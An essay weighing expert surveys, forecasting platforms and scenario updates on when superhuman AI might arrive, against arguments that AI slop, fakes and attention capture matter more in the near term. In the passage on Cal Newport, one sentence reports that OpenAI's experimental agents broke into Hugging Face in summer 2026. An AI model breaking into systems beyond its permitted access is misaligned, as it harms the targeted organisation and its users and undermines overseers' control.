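# Will superhuman AI arrive within fifty years, and do AI's social and informational harms matter more in the near term?

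## What does each side claim, and can both be right?

Superhuman AI, which many writers call superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, such as proving theorems, planning a business, drafting a contract and designing computer chips. No system yet does this across so many tasks. The debate centres on large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous collections of text and can now hold a conversation, write software and, in some cases, prove new theorems.

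Some people expect superhuman AI within fifty years, perhaps within a few, and think nothing else about the technology matters as much. Others think it improbable, remote or impossible to foresee, and care more about what AI is already doing to society. They point to AI slop, which is low-effort machine-made content that people produce in volume for money, reach or deception. They also point to convincing fakes that cost little to make, and to attention capture, which is design that takes more of people's time and focus than they would choose to give on reflection.

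The fifty-year window runs from 2026 to 2076, and the near term is the next five to ten years. Most of the disagreement over where to put effort is about the near term.

### How a definition moves a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, a lower bar than superhuman AI, but definitions vary. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use the term for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, cite a much more demanding definition, an AI that can do everything a human can do. They consider the concept flawed, partly because they doubt that even human intelligence is general. Definitions of superintelligence also vary. When celebrities and scientists called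 in October 2025 for a ban on developing it, Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, described it as AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity, a higher bar than exceeding that of the best individual.

Surveys of researchers mostly use a third term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who publish in AI, defines it as AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is broader than superhuman AI because "every task" includes plumbing and nursing, but it compares machines with ordinary workers rather than with the best people alive.

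Researchers in the same surveys also estimated when labour could be fully automated, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest round, in December 2024, the 1,580 respondents put a 50 per cent chance on HLMI by 2042 and on full automation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

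That 56-year gap is odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. A machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation, so a consistent respondent would give a date for occupations no later than the date for tasks. The survey paper says the cause is unclear, and suggests that the definitions and the framing of the questions account for part of it. Because of the gap, one writer can cite the survey to say that researchers expect the decisive moment in 2042, and another can cite it to say 2098.

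A lower standard brings the forecast date even closer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well LLMs performed on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. They estimate that, if recent trends persist, the best models will complete most such tasks with 88 to 97 per cent success by 2030. Any such forecast has to be read with its definition of success, which here is "minimally sufficient quality", a long way from outperforming the best people.

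### Three claims inside one quarrel

People who argue about superhuman AI and slop are usually arguing about three things at once.

- **Timing.** Will superhuman AI arrive by 2076? The evidence is about trends, obstacles and the record of past forecasts.
- **Harm.** Are slop, fakery and attention capture damaging society now? Here the evidence comes from studies of what people see, believe and do, and it would be exactly as strong or weak if superhuman AI were impossible.
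- **Priority.** Which of the two deserves more effort? This depends on the other two answers, and also on what effort can achieve, on whether work on one problem takes anything away from the other, and on how much a person cares about a large uncertain loss compared with a smaller certain one.

An answer about timing doesn't settle the question of harm. Forecasters routinely treat the two separately. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* collected views from a standing panel of scientists, economists and experienced forecasters on AI timelines, as well as on how AI will affect people's ability to solve problems, think creatively and form meaningful relationships.

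The claims can still affect one another in practice. A more capable system might make better fakes, so a person who expects rapid progress has some reason to expect worse social harm later, though this is not evidence of how bad the harm is today.

If the timing of superhuman AI and the seriousness of AI's present harms are independent questions, a sensible person should be able to hold any of the four combinations of "soon or not soon" and "serious present harm or not". If "soon" loosely means within about twenty years, each combination has someone who holds it or comes close.

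Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the current AI boom, thinks that superhuman AI may come soon and that AI's present harm is serious. When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he no longer believed machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, and that his immediate worry was an internet full of false photos, videos and text. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Its 272 participants placed false information among the five most severe sources of harm over the next five years, along with dangerous AI capabilities. The ranking doesn't include a date for superhuman AI, so it shows only that experts can hold both concerns.

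The inventor Ray Kurzweil best fits the optimistic position that superhuman AI is coming soon and present harms matter little. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, and has called this humanity's "destiny". Placing him here is an inference from his argument, which rests on curves of progress that he traces back to the beginning of the universe. A decade of bad content would barely affect trends that long.

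Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, takes the opposite position on both counts. In his September 2026 essay *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that "we have no idea how to create such machines", and he thinks that enlarging LLMs will not be nearly enough. In the near term he mostly fears "cyber mayhem", like the attack in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Bits In, Bits Out*, an essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel in The Intrinsic Perspective, is a better example of concern about social decline. Hoel writes that the world is at the absolute peak of an AI hype cycle, and he complains in the subtitle that after six years of AI "the world got stupider".

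The remaining position is to expect a long wait for superhuman AI and not be much alarmed by its present harms either. The philosopher Dan Williams comes close to this view. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he doubts that superintelligence is imminent, though he offers no later date. In other essays, he has argued that people are more alarmed about online misinformation than the evidence warrants.

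In practice, people's views on AI's timing and its harms go together more often than logic requires. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2026), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, attribute part of this to a rarely stated assumption about intelligence. People who think of intelligence as a single capacity that systems have in varying degrees see superintelligence as the main risk, while those who think of it as many separate abilities see diverse threats in different areas of life, each needing its own remedy. This explanation of the pattern is plausible, but it gives no reason to think that either side's views are correct.

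### Why fifty years is so much weaker than five

The chance that superhuman AI arrives within fifty years can't be lower than the chance that it arrives within five, and it will usually be far higher. A fifty-year prediction is correct if superhuman AI arrives by 2031, but also if it arrives any time from then until 2076.

Let *h* be the chance that superhuman AI arrives in any one year, given that it has not arrived already. The chance that it arrives within *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. If *h* is 2 per cent, the chance is just under 10 per cent over five years and about 64 per cent over fifty. Someone who believed this would bet heavily against any forecast of arrival within five years and still think superhuman AI more likely than not by 2076. For the fifty-year chance to stay below 10 per cent, *h* would have to average about 0.2 per cent over the whole period. The 2 per cent figure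 is only illustrative, and a constant yearly chance is a simplification.

Someone can consistently reject *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over the work of building better AI within a few years, and still accept that superhuman AI will arrive within fifty years. Evidence that a particular method is reaching its limits, or that companies are slow to adopt new tools, counts heavily against a forecast for 2027 but much less against one for 2076, because fifty years leaves time for another method. Denying the fifty-year claim requires a lasting obstacle, such as a barrier in principle, a ban that holds, or a collapse in the funding and equipment behind the research.

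Failed predictions need the same care. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, which counts against Vinge's confidence but is only weak evidence against a date of 2060. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the literary scholar James O'Sullivan judges such misses more harshly. He notes that researchers and futurists have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the twentieth century, and have kept moving the date back. He thinks the promise survives because the date is always near enough to justify investment and far enough off to postpone accountability. His history is a good reason to distrust anybody's date, but it doesn't show that such AI will never arrive. A different weakness of the fifty-year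 claim is that nobody can check it for decades, and a government that accepts it learns very little about what to do next year.

### What the sceptic needs from a long wait

People who consider slop and lost attention the more pressing problem generally assume that superhuman AI is a long way off. The harms they describe build up gradually, through worse information, weaker trust and habits that are hard to undo. If superhuman AI is forty years away, there is time to prepare for it later, and these gradual harms will be most of what AI does to anyone now middle-aged.

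If superhuman AI were only five years away, AI's social and informational harms would be the same size. A pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice has lost them whatever the laboratories build in 2031. But it would no longer follow that these harms matter more in the near term. The erosion of public knowledge would have only a few years to accumulate before something possibly much larger overtook it, and superhuman AI could no longer be left for later. The sceptic could still defend her ranking with respectable arguments that don't require a distant date. She might say that a society that can't agree on facts will handle the arrival badly, so repairing public knowledge is itself preparation, or that effort spent on superhuman AI achieves nothing anyway.

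Sceptics who call the date of superhuman AI unknowable must accept that it could be near. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who deliberately limited his analysis of AI's impact to ten years. That limit makes sense for an economic estimate, but it does not justify planning as though little will happen afterwards. Williams, who is broadly on the sceptics' side, concedes that their arguments are not conclusive, so they must allow that believers in imminent superintelligence might be right. He thinks this should weigh heavily on collective decisions. Believers must also allow for being wrong about the timing. If superintelligence takes forty years to arrive, the expectation that it was imminent will not have justified neglecting the harms of the intervening decades.

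### The camps, and where they divide

AI laboratory leaders and short-timeline forecasters expect superhuman AI within years through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Scholars who regard AI as "normal technology", among them the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, expect its effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity did. Critics of current methods, such as Newport, think LLMs are the wrong technology for building superhuman AI. Critics of present harms put workplace surveillance, biased algorithms, fakery and corporate power first, and some, including O'Sullivan, add that talk of superintelligence distracts from these problems. The journalist Brian Merchant, another of these critics, denies in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) that AI will exterminate humanity and considers what the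 big technology companies are really doing bad enough.

Where people work partly predicts which side they take. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the AI company Anthropic, found that 91 per cent of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. Staff see new models early, but their careers and often their money depend on the answer, so the figure is better evidence of what the laboratories believe than of what will happen. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers, also found that academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories.

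Fisher and Severini sort the disputants more abstractly, into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", who do not. They set aside whether the change would be good or bad, so their scheme covers the dispute over timing but not slop. Both camps have a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, regard the transformation as inevitable. Weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak sceptics also make forecasts, but they use different curves. The best known is Theodore Modis, who holds that growth under competition always levels off in an S-shape. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent, but use in the United States now stands near 92 per cent. Strong sceptics, such as Acemoglu and the philosopher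 Margaret Boden, decline to make long-range forecasts or give them little weight.

According to Fisher and Severini, the camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and how technical progress will unfold in the long run. They suggest that progress depends on whether innovations multiply faster than bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold other advances back. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates; if innovations do, growth is runaway; if both multiply at the same rate, growth stays steady. They cite a 2020 estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which favours the sceptics.

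Fisher and Severini think that science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions, and that transformationalists carry a heavy burden because they need a favourable answer to every one. That seems right as an objection to claims of inevitability. The claim that superhuman AI will probably exist by 2076 requires less. Superhuman AI is defined by performance, so a machine could qualify without understanding anything in the philosopher's sense. It doesn't require runaway growth either, since fifty years of steady progress might be enough. And the race between innovations and bottlenecks is no longer entirely unmeasurable, because researchers have begun to estimate how much AI is speeding up its own development.

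## What do expert surveys and forecasters say about the next fifty years?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016, which makes it possible to see how their forecasts have changed. In 2016, respondents put a 50 per cent chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, the last of which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, as Portfolio reports. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Respondents answer on the condition that science continues without major disruption, so their forecasts don't account for world wars, lasting bans or long pauses.

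*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 wave, with 2,778 respondents, as the largest survey of its kind. The forecast date for HLMI was 12 or 13 years earlier than in the 2022 wave, depending on which published figure for 2022 one uses. AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new questions can't explain the shift. The likely cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, between the two waves, and after which a great many people revised what they thought machines could do.

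These researchers have predicted an earlier date in each survey wave, so O'Sullivan's complaint that the promised date keeps being pushed back doesn't apply to them. Their date could still be wrong, but since their revisions have all gone in the same direction, they may have been revising too slowly.

Analysts calculate these years from survey answers in which each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2090. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three people's curves give HLMI a 90, 45 and 20 per cent chance by 2042. The average is just under 52 per cent, so an analyst who averages the curves will put the 50 per cent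 date slightly before 2042. An analyst who takes the middle curve, at 45 per cent, will put it later, using the same answers.

The form of the question matters more. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance reaches a given level, and others for the chance by a given year. Differences of this kind, with the definition unchanged, can move the result by ten to 15 years, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. (Language models wrote most of its first draft, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

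### Every task or every occupation

Forecasts shift by much more than ten to 15 years when AI Impacts asks about occupations instead of tasks. In the 2023 wave, the date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI. The gap was about 105 years in 2022, when the date for full automation was 2164, and 56 years in December 2024, still longer than the fifty-year window.

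Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation takes economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's definition requires only that people could build the machines, whether or not anyone buys them. Another explanation, though only a guess, is that occupations are easier to picture than tasks. Respondents asked about "every occupation" may imagine a midwife or a judge and think of what a machine might get wrong in that job, whereas "every task" may suggest only a rising line on a chart. If so, respondents form an opinion when asked, partly in response to the wording, rather than reporting one they already held.

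This is a serious problem for the fifty-year claim, because whether researchers think such machines are more likely than not by 2076 depends on how the question is worded. The HLMI dates of 2047 and 2042 fall well before 2076, while the full-automation dates of 2116 and 2098 fall well after it. Averaging them would not help, since it would produce a date that no respondent gave.

The medians still show that the idea of machines overtaking human workers this century is common among people who publish in the field, not just at a few companies. Even a median of 2098 is compatible with a substantial chance by 2076. The median dates have also moved earlier under both of AI Impacts' wordings, with the date for full automation moving 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone. Sarma and colleagues treat the direction as robust and the exact years as highly sensitive to definition and method, which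 seems right.

### What the panel's 80 per cent implies for 2076

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, and also surveyed superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Here AGI means AI that is better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

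Multiplying the experts' two answers gives a rough chance of AGI by 2050:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 per cent.

The chance by 2076 must lie between the 40 per cent for 2050 and the 80 per cent for 2100. If the remaining 40 percentage points were spread evenly from 2050 to 2100, the 26 years to 2076 would add about 21 points, for a total of roughly 61 per cent. Someone whose best guess is 2050 would probably give more weight to the 2050s than to the 2090s, which would push the total higher.

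The 40 per cent figure is rough because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. For example, suppose three experts, Anna, Ben and Carla, answer both questions. Anna gives AGI a 95 per cent chance before 2100 and, if it comes at all, a 90 per cent chance of coming by 2050. Ben's answers are 80 and 20 per cent, and Carla's are 50 and 50. The median answers are 80 and 50, which multiply to 40 per cent. But Anna's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 86 per cent, Ben's is 16 and Carla's is 25, so the median is 25 per cent. Other sets of answers would put it above 40. The multiplication would be exact if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions. They may nearly do so, since people who doubt that AGI will come this century probably also expect it late if it comes, but we can't tell from the two medians alone.

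The panel's definition of AGI is, on the whole, easier to meet than the definition of superhuman AI. A program that drafts better contracts than nine lawyers in ten can still draft worse ones than the best lawyer in the country. The panel's definition is stricter in one way, because it covers every non-physical occupation, while superhuman AI needs only nearly all intellectual tasks. Forecasters disagree about how long getting from AGI to superhuman AI would take. Some expect months, because AGI would speed up AI research, and others expect a long delay. The probability of superhuman AI by 2076 is therefore probably somewhat lower than the 40 to 80 per cent given for AGI.

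The panel's AGI question is also odd because it is about what panellists will agree on. An expert who thinks AGI likely, but expects colleagues to keep raising the standard for it, should give a number below her own estimate. The institute had trouble with a similar question when it launched the panel. It asked experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI, and first reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as though it were the probability of the scenario. But a forecaster could be certain that no such scenario will occur and still expect a quarter of her colleagues to say that it has. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, much of it apparently from a blogger called titotal, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

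Some of the panel's forecasts can be checked much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, with an 80 per cent success rate as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. On this question, as on AGI, the superforecasters, who are chosen for their forecasting record, expect faster progress than the experts.

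### Metaculus and a small poll

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast and revise it at any time, and the site combines the forecasts into a running community estimate. To count as the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a single system must, among other things, pass a long Turing test against questioners who are trying to expose it, and assemble a complicated model car from its parts. A separate question on "weakly general AI" has easier tests and doesn't require a robot. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed community estimates of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, each from somewhat fewer than 2,000 forecasters.

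Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this type shortened from about fifty years away to about five years away as of 2025, even where the tests involve robotics. Explicit tests remove much of the vagueness in "every task", but they also make the target narrower than it sounds, because an AI could pass all of them and still be a mediocre scientist. Most of the forecasters are self-selected volunteers who read the same news.

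A poll that the outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026 deserves less weight because it covered only 103 researchers, but it shows how loosely researchers can hold their opinions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent said AGI, defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already exists. Another 43.7 per cent expected it within five years. Yet 52.4 per cent said that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. These figures total more than 100 per cent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 18 per cent said both that AGI exists or will within five years and that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, and others may not have compared their answers. The same researchers were more cautious about superintelligence, which 5.9 per cent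 said already exists and 12.7 per cent thought was more than 25 years away.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind, twice

The detailed forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group forecasts separate dates for a series of milestones. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good that the company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI matches or exceeds the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is very close to superhuman AI.

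| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (AI research by AI accelerates sharply) | 2027 as the single likeliest year; Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, who had said late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029, for Kokotajlo |
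| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, for all the authors |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he and other members of the team had medians later than 2027, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

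In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model, and its forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. According to the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), this was mainly because the group now expected less help from AI in AI research before coding was fully automated. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder more than a year earlier, and in August the group shortened its timelines slightly again. The table's representative dates for December 2025 come from 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese trade-press column whose writer had thought the original scenario close to fortune-telling.

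Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts substantially in November, after METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030.

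Two informed groups made very different forecasts in the same year. One gave superhuman AI about an even chance of arriving before 2028. The other, an expert panel, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, which is a lower standard, assuming it arrives this century. Different definitions explain very little of this gap, because the group with the higher standard gave the earlier date.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, expected fast progress but thought that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, "but not so far under 50%". He thought full superintelligence in 2027 was possible but objected to treating it as the baseline. If nobody slows the work down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

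The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely backed METR's findings in an explainer, but grew uneasy about the conclusions people drew from them. Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, not whether a system that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. People with long timelines tend to doubt that step because they expect progress in other fields to depend on data that must first be collected. METR's findings gave them no reason to drop that view. This is a good objection to the 35 to 65 per cent, though it leaves the forecast for AI research largely unchanged.

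### Who has been wrong, and in which direction

The best-known failed forecasts about AI were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. They had watched early programs prove theorems in logic and play passable draughts, and assumed that the rest would follow, which shows that even great experts can mistake a narrow success for a general one. Simon was predicting something close to HLMI, which still hasn't arrived more than forty years after his deadline.

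Recent forecasts that missed have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had scored at that standard. A single miss doesn't discredit a forecaster, since something with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But the result favours the specialists' forecast over the superforecasters' by a factor of nearly four (8.6 divided by 2.3), and it favours a fifty-fifty forecast over both.

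In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, predicted how well AI agents would handle software tasks by the end of the year. Her median forecast was that they would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours, with a low guess of 15 hours and a high guess of 40. In February, METR estimated this task length at about 12 hours for a new Anthropic model, up from about five for the model before it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that her forecast now looked much too conservative and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by December.

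She conceded that the pace of progress had made her forecast of 24 hours implausible, although the estimate of twelve hours was still only half that. She also acknowledges that the measurement is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had few tasks long enough to tell strong models apart. It may be impossible to score either of her forecasts properly.

Kokotajlo's reputation rests mainly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly predicted that chatbots would be in everyday use and that models would work through problems in words before answering. He also expected AI-tuned propaganda and censorship to split the internet into hostile ideological territories, which has happened to a much smaller degree so far, if at all.

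Assessments of *AI 2027*'s accuracy vary with the date and the measure used. By January 2026 Kokotajlo was saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which cites *The Guardian*. By November his team judged that progress was running ahead of the scenario. Ramez Naam, a technologist and investor, disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI, and concludes that the scenario badly overestimates the length of real research task that AI can handle, and that the gap is growing. He and Kokotajlo's team could both be right, since a company's models can improve faster on tests than on messy work. It is not yet known whether the scenario's central event, an intelligence explosion in 2027, will happen.

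In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, scored forecasts about AI in 2025. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The group with longer timelines was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This makes sense if the camps mostly agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what those scores will lead to. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Readers can't use a good record on benchmarks to decide which of the two to believe about 2040. Only a few of the questions that would separate their views have been resolved, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

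### Who answers, and who copies whom

AI Impacts sent the latest wave of its survey to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal in 2023, and about 10 per cent replied. People with strong feelings about AI's future may be more likely to answer a long questionnaire about it, but they could be enthusiasts, worriers or people who think AI is overhyped, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess. AI Impacts' researchers are more confident about another bias. The leading companies now publish less at these venues, so their staff are probably under-represented, as Portfolio notes. The answers were also more than 18 months old by the time they were published, which is a long time in this field.

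The survey's dates would probably be earlier if it had included more company researchers. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, including academics and laboratory staff, in August and September 2025, and found the academics more doubtful about explosive growth. But 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and as a group they accepted that recursive self-improvement was possible. They disagreed about when it might happen and what to do about it.

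Everyone in this debate has a stake in the answer, including people outside the laboratories. A professor whose life's work lies outside large language models, for example, has reasons to hope that they will stall. Finding a motive doesn't show in which direction a forecast is wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, which is sensible but hard to arrange when those organisations hold the most informative data.

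Incentives can't fully explain the disagreement, either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Herding is harder to see, and may matter more. Surveys, forecasting sites and models built from computing trends are not very independent of one another. The people who answer surveys read the forecasting sites, the people on the sites read the modellers, and they all tried ChatGPT in the same winter. Sarma and colleagues treat it as a stronger signal when all three methods move earlier together, but these shared influences make the agreement less informative. Forecasts also move later together. In January 2026, according to HotNews.ro, Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, said that many people had lengthened their timelines over the previous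 year as they noticed how uneven AI's performance was. Ten months later, many of those people were shortening their timelines again.

Mowshowitz thinks much of the November shift in forecasts came from people catching up with evidence they should have taken into account months before. The companies had been saying for some time that their research was accelerating, and few had believed them. He writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected the acceleration. According to thezvi's earlier post, Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one METR reported at only about 4 per cent. Mowshowitz may be right that the forecasters were slow, but they may also have overreacted once a respected source made it acceptable to change their views.

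The November forecasts rely heavily on one document, METR's report, which Lifland's team named as the biggest single influence on their new dates. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the estimate that AI itself causes about 80 per cent of the speed-up, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR concedes that readers of the public version therefore have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Several forecasters moved their dates to 2027 within days of reading the report, so together their changes count as roughly one piece of evidence, and most of the people citing the report haven't been able to check the redacted reasoning.

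## Why expect superhuman AI within fifty years at all?

Forecasters influence one another, so their reasons need separate testing. Most of the reasons for expecting superhuman AI within decades predate the current boom. Brains exist, computing power keeps getting cheaper, sustained research often reaches its goal, and a great deal of money is now at stake in this research.

### The argument from brains

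In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that people would more probably than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the case that such a machine is possible has held up better. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets that case out in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Slightly simplified, it runs:

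1. The brain is a machine, a system of parts that interact according to physical laws.
2. People will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves.
3. An emulation that behaves like a person would be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI, unless something stops people from building it.

Several philosophers and scientists have denied that a computer could do this. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary program can reproduce. Chalmers replies that those processes would still be physical, so engineers could in principle build devices that use them. The philosopher John Searle objects that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. That wouldn't matter here, because the definition of superhuman AI concerns only performance.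 Emulation would fail if something non-physical steered the brain and could not be copied. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

The second premise is the weakest. Nobody knows how to emulate a human brain, and it might take centuries to learn. Chalmers therefore offers another argument that doesn't require brain scans. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Any creature able to consider how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so our existence is little evidence of how easy it was.

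Reaching the human level also doesn't guarantee passing it. Emulating a mediocre mathematician more accurately, for example, would not produce a better mathematician. But Chalmers thinks most other methods could be extended. If a learning algorithm produced a human-level system, researchers could soon improve the algorithm or run it for longer. This would be false only if human intelligence were at a limit, or if people could build systems as intelligent as themselves but no more so, and neither looks likely.

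The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a better objection, that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can simply go up. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In an open letter to Pinker, Alexander answers the first point by citing a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on any benchmark, from grammar to software engineering. So far, models that are better at one thing have usually been better at the rest. Pinker's second point is harder to dismiss, because a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a chemist still has to wait for the reaction to finish. But chemists have to wait too, so the delay limits how far a machine could outperform them and doesn't prevent it from doing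 so.

Alexander adds that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to level off just below human ability. That is right, but nobody has a compelling reason to expect it to level off far above human ability either.

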